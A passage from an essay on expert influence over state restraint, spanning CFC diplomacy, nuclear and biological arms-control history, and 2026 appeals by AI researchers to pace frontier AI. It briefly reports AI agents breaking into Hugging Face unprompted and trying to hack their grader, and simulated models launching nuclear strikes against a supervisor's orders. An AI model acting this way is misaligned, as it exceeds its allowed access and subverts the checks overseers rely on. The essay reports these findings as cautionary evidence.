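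Litfin also argued that the Antarctic hole affected the talks even though the delegates had formally set it aside, because they all knew about it and it made precaution seem more reasonable. Her account explains better than Haas's why governments with the same evidence wanted different things. But her brokers were often members of his community, and their framing worked only because chemists agreed on how long CFCs last in the air.

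Edward Parson emphasized formal assessments in his detailed 2003 history of the ozone negotiations. Single discoveries and scientists' public campaigns had little effect on policy in the early 1980s, because each side could cite the study it liked. The 1986 assessment gave governments one authoritative account, and its forecast that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious harm made inaction hard to defend.

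*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the assumptions that science drives policy and that governments need a single international assessment. The American aerosol ban supports this view, because the United States acted in 1978 without such an assessment. Parson's argument fits the years after 1987 better. The protocol required governments to review their limits at least every four years, after hearing from expert panels on the science, the effects and the available technology. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach "start and strengthen" and notes that governments receive the independent technical advice unedited.

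Many of the experts on what became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel came from companies that used the chemicals. Engineers who cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 knew which substitutes worked, and a company that had found one had little reason to protect its suppliers' sales. In 1989 the experts reported that the world could eliminate at least 95 per cent of CFC use by 2000. In London the following year, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Each tighter limit gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes, and the substitutes they found let the panel recommend further limits.

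The scientific panel still works this way. Hundreds of experts contributed to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), whose full text is due at the end of the year.

### The explanation from interests

Governments may have limited CFCs because the benefits exceeded the costs. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly from avoided cancer deaths. Even if no other country had acted, the American benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The exact sums are open to doubt because they depend on how economists value lives saved many decades later, but the Protocol's benefits to the United States would exceed its costs even if they were a hundredth of the estimate.

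Only a few dozen factories worldwide made CFCs, most of them in the United States, Western Europe and Japan. DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The company could also expect to sell the substitutes, which were harder to make and more profitable. In 1986 DuPont said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it joined other American companies in supporting an international limit on growth.

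Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, grants that regulation forced some innovation but thinks scholars have overlooked the power companies had from controlling technology. Manufacturers knew more than any official about what could replace CFCs and how soon, so they could influence which limits governments considered possible.

DuPont's behaviour in 1988 is difficult to explain by profit alone. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts and that the company would not stop producing CFCs. The panel on ozone trends, which included a DuPont scientist, published its findings on 15 March, and nine days later the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The findings were new evidence, while the market for substitutes had not changed since Heckert's statement. DuPont had also promised years earlier to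 stop production if the science warranted it, which made continuing embarrassing and perhaps legally risky.

The United States led, and cabinet opponents of limiting CFCs lost, because the country stood to benefit so much. But the EPA could calculate those benefits only because chemists had worked out what CFCs did to the ozone layer and epidemiologists knew how ultraviolet light affects skin. The country had the same interest in protecting the ozone layer in 1970, but nobody knew it. Without the scientists, governments would probably have acted only after the damage was obvious, and it would have continued for many more decades because CFCs last so long in the air. Governments accepted a limit because it served their interests, and the experts' work led them to adopt it sooner and make it stricter.

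### Bringing in developing countries

A treaty among only the existing producers would eventually have failed. China and India used few CFCs in 1987 but planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. If they stayed outside the treaty, companies could also move production there and ship CFCs back.

The protocol dealt with this partly through trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each time a country joined, those still outside lost a supplier and a market, so staying out became more costly. Developing countries with low CFC consumption could join and wait ten years before the limits applied to them.

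Trade restrictions could not force the largest developing countries to join, because those countries could make their own CFCs. China and India said the rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the change. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, starting with $160 million over three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The White House had opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it agreed to it after pressure from allies, Congress and industry. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

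The fund still operates. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

### The unexpected emissions from China

Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010. China, which the Multilateral Fund had paid to close its CFC factories, reported that it had stopped early. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that global emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Leaks from old buildings and refrigerators could not account for the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

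That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they made foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced part of the increase with instruments on islands in South Korea and Japan, using weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because too few stations measured the air over other regions.

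The Chinese government inspected thousands of sites, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. It reported finding only small producers, whose output was too low to explain what the instruments had measured. Global emissions still fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. The timing strongly suggests that exposure led to the fall.

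There is no sign that China's leaders ordered the violation. They had promised to end production, had taken money to do it and gained little from cheap foam. Local companies broke the rules, and local officials missed or tolerated it. Once foreign scientists and campaigners made the problem public, the party-state could stop the violation quickly because its leaders already wanted the limit to hold. By contrast, the Soviet leadership had approved its biological weapons programme, and outsiders had no instrument that could detect it from across the border.

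Even with such instruments, the first published warning came about six years after the rise began. Governments now face a similar gap with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they added to the protocol in 2016. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports imply. Governments meeting in Kigali encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

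### Where recovery stands

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the 2022 assessment's forecast that, under present policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

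The ozone hole varies in size from year to year with the weather. The WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 9.6 million square miles during the peak season. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

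An exemption in the treaty is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. In the 1990s the technology panel estimated that well-run plants leaked about 0.5 per cent of these substances, and experts expected feedstock use to decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and found that reported feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They project that, unless companies reduce the leaks, chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. Governments discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

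## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

Among the sixteen episodes in the table below, the phase-out of CFCs is the clearest success and the hydrogen bomb the clearest failure. The last three columns show the levels at which experts can affect a state: the agenda, the decision, and whether a limit was still in force ten years later. "Cost" means what leaders thought at the time they would give up, and they were sometimes badly wrong. Every entry is a judgment, and several are open to dispute.

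| Episode | Did experts agree? | Access | Second venue | Cost of restraint | Means of checking | Agenda | Decision | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | No | Poor | None | High | Not needed | Barely | No effect | – |
| International control, 1946 | Broadly | Good | United Nations | High | Ownership of mines and plants | Yes | An offer only | – |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Official advisers did | Good | Congress, which wanted the bomb | High | Detection of tests | Yes | No effect | – |
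| American test ban policy, 1957–63 | No | Very good | Senate, public | High for a full ban, low for a partial one | From outside, except underground | Yes | Partial ban | Yes |
| American missile defence, 1967–72 | Mostly | Good, then falling | Senate, press | Moderate | Satellites | Yes | Shaped the treaty | Yes |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | Mostly | Falling | Senate | High | None from outside | Yes | No effect | – |
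| Soviet tests under Khrushchev, 1958–62 | Few spoke up | Direct | None | High | Disputed | Briefly | No effect | – |
| Soviet tests under Gorbachev, 1985–87 | Reformers did | Direct | Foreign scientists, press | Moderate | Seismic stations | Yes | Helped sustain a halt | No |
| Soviet missile defence, 1983–87 | Reformers did | Direct | Foreign scientists | Low | Satellites | Yes | Probably large | State collapsed |
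| American biological weapons, 1969–70 | Mostly | Good | Congress, press | Low | None | Yes | Made it broader | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970–71 | Leading adviser wanted weapons | Direct | None | High | None | For weapons | Expansion | – |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly | Very good | Congress, city councils | Low | Grants, local committees | Yes | Large | Yes, but looser |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–26 | No | Moderate | Congress, press | Low | Grant conditions | Yes | Some | No |
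| Edited embryos in China, 2018–21 | Yes | After the event | Press | Low | Difficult | Yes | Content of the rules | Too early |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Mostly | Good | Press | Very low | Grant conditions | Yes | Funding ban | Too early |
| CFCs, 1974–92 | Broadly | Good | Congress, courts, press | Low | Air measurements | Yes | Sooner and stricter | Yes |

In the six episodes where leaders thought they had a lot to lose by holding back, the government went ahead every time. In the other ten, experts had at least some effect on the decision. Experts' direct access to leaders was a much weaker predictor of the outcome. Soviet scientists reached the country's leader in all four Soviet episodes, with results that ranged from a halt in testing to a larger germ weapons programme.

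### Three close comparisons

In both the hydrogen bomb and missile defence debates, most of the president's advisers opposed the weapon. They lost on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but got much of what they wanted on missile defence in 1972. By then, outsiders knew enough about missile defence to criticize it, half the Senate would vote against it, and satellites could detect the radars it needed. But much else had also changed in the twenty years between the two decisions, including the Soviet Union reaching parity in missiles.

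The multiple warheads of 1970 make a closer comparison with missile defence. Many of the same scientists opposed both, in the same years and with similar freedom to speak. The Senate overwhelmingly backed a resolution against the warheads but split evenly on missile defence. Yet the 1972 treaty limited missile defence and not the warheads. Support in Congress therefore cannot explain the difference, though the resolution was easy to vote for because it cut no money. The Pentagon valued the warheads more, and nobody could count them from outside the missile.

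Khrushchev and Gorbachev ruled through much the same institutions, and both heard directly from eminent physicists who wanted to stop nuclear tests. But Gorbachev knew much less about weapons and led a weaker economy. The comparison shows that experts' access to a leader is not enough to restrain him, but it cannot separate the effect of the leader's outlook from the effect of economic pressure.

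The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes show the effect of a different factor, the advice leaders received from scientists. Both governments had nuclear arsenals, and neither could inspect the other. But American leaders heard from scientists who thought germ weapons unnecessary, while Soviet leaders heard a leading biologist promise better ones, and secrecy excluded almost everyone who might have challenged him. The two countries probably stood to lose about the same amount by giving up germ weapons, but Soviet leaders thought they would lose much more.

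### Which conditions mattered

Limits took hold only where someone with the power to adopt or block them could accept the losses they would bring. Experts sometimes reduced those losses by showing that a weapon would not work or that a chemical did more harm than good. They persuaded no government in the table to give up something it still considered vital.

Experts also needed someone with that power to listen to them, though not always the leader. President Johnson overrode his science advisers on missile defence in 1967, but their case then found more support in the Senate.

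A government also had to feel safe even if a rival cheated. Verification provided that assurance for limits on missile defence and on tests in the atmosphere. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without verification because it had decided it was better off without them whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev's testing halt depended on American restraint and lapsed when the United States kept testing.

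In a larger sample, governments often signed agreements without formal checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. But governments can watch one another by satellite even without treaty inspectors. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show how often a lack of verification prevented an agreement.

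*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly divides the conditions for success into the desirability and feasibility of limits. Desirability depends on how leaders weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors and its effect on stability.

Other conditions helped without being necessary. Agreement among experts made their advice harder to dismiss, which fits Cross's argument that more cohesive communities have more influence. But Teller's support for missile defence did not prevent the 1972 treaty, and broad expert agreement on international control in 1946 led only to an offer. Public alarm also helped, after fallout reached milk and nerve gas killed sheep in Utah. It also helped when there was a cheap substitute for what the state would give up.

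Official rank, moral arguments and correct technical judgment were not enough on their own. Oppenheimer's committee failed in 1949 even though it had official rank and made moral arguments, and York later concluded that its technical judgment was also correct.

Earlier research, which Cross summarizes, found that expert communities persuade more easily when an issue is uncertain, when the data are quantitative and when the problem concerns nature rather than society. The table suggests that the kind of uncertainty also matters. Governments turned to chemists when they were uncertain about the atmosphere, but physicists had no special authority when the uncertainty was about Stalin's intentions in 1950.

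### What centralization did

Concentrated authority made the result depend more heavily on one person, which widened the range of outcomes without favouring restraint. Gorbachev could halt tests over the objections of hardliners, and Brezhnev's government could expand a germ weapons programme with almost no opposition. The same was true when American presidents could decide alone. Nixon renounced biological weapons by order, and Reagan announced a missile shield after consulting very few people.

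Evangelista argues that centralized states are hard to gain access to but carry out the advice they accept. His argument has some support from outside the nuclear field. *Nonprofit environmental organizations in world politics* likewise argues that environmental groups find more ways to gain access in open societies but are more likely to succeed in centralized ones once they have it.

Access to a powerful leader did not protect the adviser. According to Kojevnikov, the physicist Pyotr Kapitza gained the rare privilege of writing personally to Stalin. Kojevnikov traces both the privileges and the mistreatment of Soviet scientists to the extraordinary importance the state attached to science.

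Restricting information to a few people worked more consistently against restraint, because those people usually wanted to build the weapon. Secrecy kept Soviet biologists from challenging Ovchinnikov's promises and prevented Oppenheimer's committee from answering its critics in public. Velikhov is a partial exception, because secrecy inside the government made Gorbachev value him as an independent source.

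Secrecy does not explain every defeat, since Byrnes and Acheson both heard the scientists' case and rejected it.

### Limits of the comparison

Sixteen episodes are too few to test these conditions properly, because five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the table can show at most half of them. The episodes are also not independent, since some of the same scientists were involved in more than one. DuBridge advised against both the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, and Garwin criticized missile defence in Washington and then explained its weaknesses to Velikhov's group.

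Historians also know these episodes because the dispute became public or an archive opened. A scientist who privately talked a minister out of a weapon, or who objected and lost, may have left no record. Much of the surviving evidence comes from participants, who have reason to remember their own part as important. Brooks and Wohlforth complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few simple accounts of the material incentives.

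The cost column would be circular if we judged that restraint required little sacrifice because a government accepted it. Officials' statements from before the decision are a better guide. The Joint Chiefs, for example, had objected on record to a full test ban before the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

The scientists' influence on these decisions is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the decisions without them. The publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers consider the influence of scientists and peace activists on the Cold War negligible. Hatz notes that researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history face the same difficulty, and that some generalize from a single case.

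In many of the successes, too, no powerful ministry or armed service strongly wanted to go ahead. This was true of CFCs and most of the biological cases. The remaining successes in the table are the ABM Treaty, Gorbachev's testing halt, the Soviet decision not to copy Reagan's shield, and a test ban that let testing continue underground. Lack of money also favoured the testing halt and the decision not to copy the shield, and the high cost of missile defence favoured the ABM Treaty. The evidence that experts can restrain a determined state is therefore thin.

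### The case for AI researchers in arms control

In 2019, Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. Contrary to common assumptions, he argued that an AI arms race is not inevitable and that states may heed calls for limits that conflict with their interests. He thought governments can slow or even avert arms races, and that small, well-organized communities of experts can spur arms control. He also expected many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents, which would give states their own reasons to be careful.

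The ABM Treaty supports a modest version of this claim. A fairly small group of scientists and strategists gave two governments a reason to limit defences when both could accept such limits. But Ovchinnikov and a few allies also helped start a weapons programme, so a group's size and organization do not determine whether it promotes restraint or weapons development.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, call on AI researchers to take a leading role. Their argument begins with verification. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance what an AI model will do.

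Fujimoto and Benz add that a government might be unable to guarantee its own compliance. They cite simulated conflicts in which all five language models tended to escalate and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A government that relied on such a model could break an agreement without meaning to. The models were older and the crises were invented, so the results show a possible failure but not how likely it is in a real command system.

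They want AI researchers to develop verification tools, to test whether limiting computing power would make military systems less dangerous, and to study how rivals' AI systems could cooperate. They concede that it may be too early for AI treaties and suggest that governments start by sharing information.

The historical cases give some support to preparing early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). But better seismology did not persuade the Joint Chiefs in the 1960s. Technical work can remove an objection to a limit, but it does not necessarily give a government a reason to want that limit.

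### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use the comparison and lists the critics' main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, spreads as software and changes quickly. Experts also disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some consider the comparison a distraction from designing new rules for AI.

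Hatz replies that the differences can be useful. Learning why a nuclear inspectorate would not work for AI helps rule out a bad design, and the plans of 1946 make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy its institutions. The objection applies less to the conditions drawn from the table, since seven of the sixteen episodes concern biology or chemistry.

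Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists, offered a more specific reason for doubt in 2023. They argued that the prospects for limiting a weapon depend partly on two properties of its technology. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If this is hard, inspectors need to look closely. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If its use is widespread, close inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They studied 24 technologies, of which these are examples:

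| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits were relatively easy to check | Warships: limits that rivals checked with their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with close inspection | Cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: no limits, or limits nobody could check |

Long-range rockets show how a technology can move from one group to another. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore demanded inspections as part of a proposed missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspectors.

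Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also think that a ban on all military AI is unlikely to work, but that governments may be able to agree on narrower limits.

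One way around the first problem is to limit both civilian and military AI. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, and large data centres are easy to find because they need a lot of power and cooling. But the second problem would remain, because the records could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and how its best laboratories work. Better analysis of the records would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets. More efficient training methods would also let developers get more capability from a run below the threshold.

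The dead zone theory concerns arms agreements between states, so it does not rule out every kind of restraint. Nixon gave up biological weapons without an agreement, and the NIH regulated American laboratories through their grants. CFCs were in refrigerators worldwide, yet governments phased them out by limiting nearly all uses together. This was possible because manufacturers found substitutes. A similar limit on AI would also require governments to give up civilian benefits, making restraint a greater sacrifice.

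Tefera and colleagues recommend that willing states make rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as some states did for cluster munitions. The cluster munitions treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them less respectable, but it would not by itself restrain the states most able to build them.

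### Private developers

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that competing companies may undervalue national interests. Because companies develop the technology, a government that limited it would mostly be regulating their products, as governments did with CFCs, though it might also give up capabilities its armed forces want.

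Company-run AI projects differ from state weapons programmes in who holds authority and information. A government can have the legal power to stop a company's project but still depend on the company to learn what the system can do. Many of the experts best placed to warn officials work for these companies, whose trade secrets can keep outside critics uninformed, much as classification did in 1949.

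The American guidelines on recombinant DNA did not bind companies that took no federal money. Ordinary regulation could bind CFC manufacturers, but they had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if governments limit their most capable models.

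## AI researchers and the United States government, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. In September the heads of several of those companies called for a slowdown. President Donald Trump's administration declined to impose one and instead persuaded the companies to accept a voluntary safety agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training that year, but as of early December no federal law limited how fast a company could develop frontier AI.

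### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading company paused.

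In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could agree on it partly because it proposed no policy.

President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in the summer of 2023. In October he signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results. Experts had helped draw officials' attention to the danger, though the sudden popularity of ChatGPT would have done so anyway. Congress passed no law to support the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

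Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He believes that researchers could use such time well with today's models.

### Pacing the Frontier

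On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole field.

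The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted this option in case AI advanced too fast for them to keep up. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet. The government could have granted the request for tools without giving up any models, by funding research on verification and starting talks with other countries.

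The signatories had unusual standing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. In 1945 the army kept Leo Szilard's petition from the president, but many of these signatories had employers who helped promote their appeal. That support also made the appeal easier to distrust, because the executives who signed it ran the businesses that any limit would affect.

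The signatories agreed that the option to slow down should exist but disagreed about how to use it. In comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government became involved. Sutskever said that pacing would work only internationally and that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. The group therefore fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community about as loosely as the American arms controllers of the 1950s did.

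### The calls for a slowdown in September

Several of the companies' own researchers spoke out in early September (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

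Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it considered itself the only responsible laboratory. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

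Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following weekend and gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents that summer had alarmed him. A swarm of them had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. They had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

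He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training, much as an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

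Governments would have to help with the second step, because some forms of coordination between competitors might break the law. Under Amodei's plan, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that his company would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026).

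### The administration's reply

The most detailed answer came from David Sacks, who had been the White House AI czar until March and still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the companies were free to slow down and should ask for nothing in return. Sacks rejected any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules under which people can sue over harm from a defective product.

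Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that Trump's position contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. This left little room for the international effort the July signatories wanted.

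On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized his terms for the companies as to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make these commitments binding.

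Amodei later noted that the accord encouraged steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks before it. His proposal may have influenced the text, but embedded evaluators were the part of his plan that required the least from the government. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

Congress has been less useful to AI researchers than it was to critics of missile defence. It has passed no law on frontier AI, though it has let the states act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California then required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 the White House and its allies in Congress renewed the effort to block state laws. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that the balance of power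 in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

### The case for refusing a slowdown

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main reason on 8 September. He said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. Simple arithmetic supports his concern. If China keeps its present pace:

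lead after a slowdown = present lead − (1 − s) × T

Here s is the American pace as a fraction of its present level, and T is the length of the slowdown in months. If the United States led by eight months and its companies worked at half speed for a year, their lead would fall to two months. The loss could be worse if AI does much of the research by then, because the first country to automate that research could pull away from the others.

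The formula assumes that China does not also slow down. Chinese developers might progress more slowly if they had fewer American models to learn from or fewer advanced chips. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips for this reason, and thinks companies could pace themselves without losing the American lead. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an intense effort to negotiate with Beijing. Like Bessent, he worries that China could catch up, but he wants to test Bessent's assumption that China would refuse to slow down.

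Sacks argues that AI executives are free to stop their own projects, whereas nuclear physicists could not stop the government from building a bomb. This argument does not depend on China. Constantin reports that he told the executives they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. On this view, if they truly believe that the next model could be catastrophic, they should not need a legal favour before they stop.

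Martin describes the companies' answer as a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that slows alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and the world is no safer if the other company builds the dangerous system. Sacks told the companies to agree among themselves, but agreements between competitors face the most scrutiny under antitrust law, and he opposed the waiver that would protect such an agreement. The government could help without a general waiver, because the Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement.

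The administration also had reason to suspect the companies' motives. A large company can afford approval procedures that would be too expensive for a new competitor, and DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours regulation, complained that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates frontier models and which Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator.

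Amodei's next essay, on 30 November, answered part of this charge. He opposed any general federal ban on stricter state rules. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said that a company should not escape liability merely by complying with AI legislation. He was therefore asking for regulation in addition to product liability, whereas Sacks had criticized replacing liability with regulation.

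A slowdown would be economically costly even for a government that distrusts the companies. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American economic output in 2027, and AI shares fell after the September appeals. This economic cost and the fear of China place a mandatory slowdown among the high-cost cases, in which experts have rarely succeeded. But these objections apply less to the July request, because if the United States cannot slow down unless China does too, it has more reason to develop ways of checking whether both have done so.

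### Researchers who disagree with the warnings

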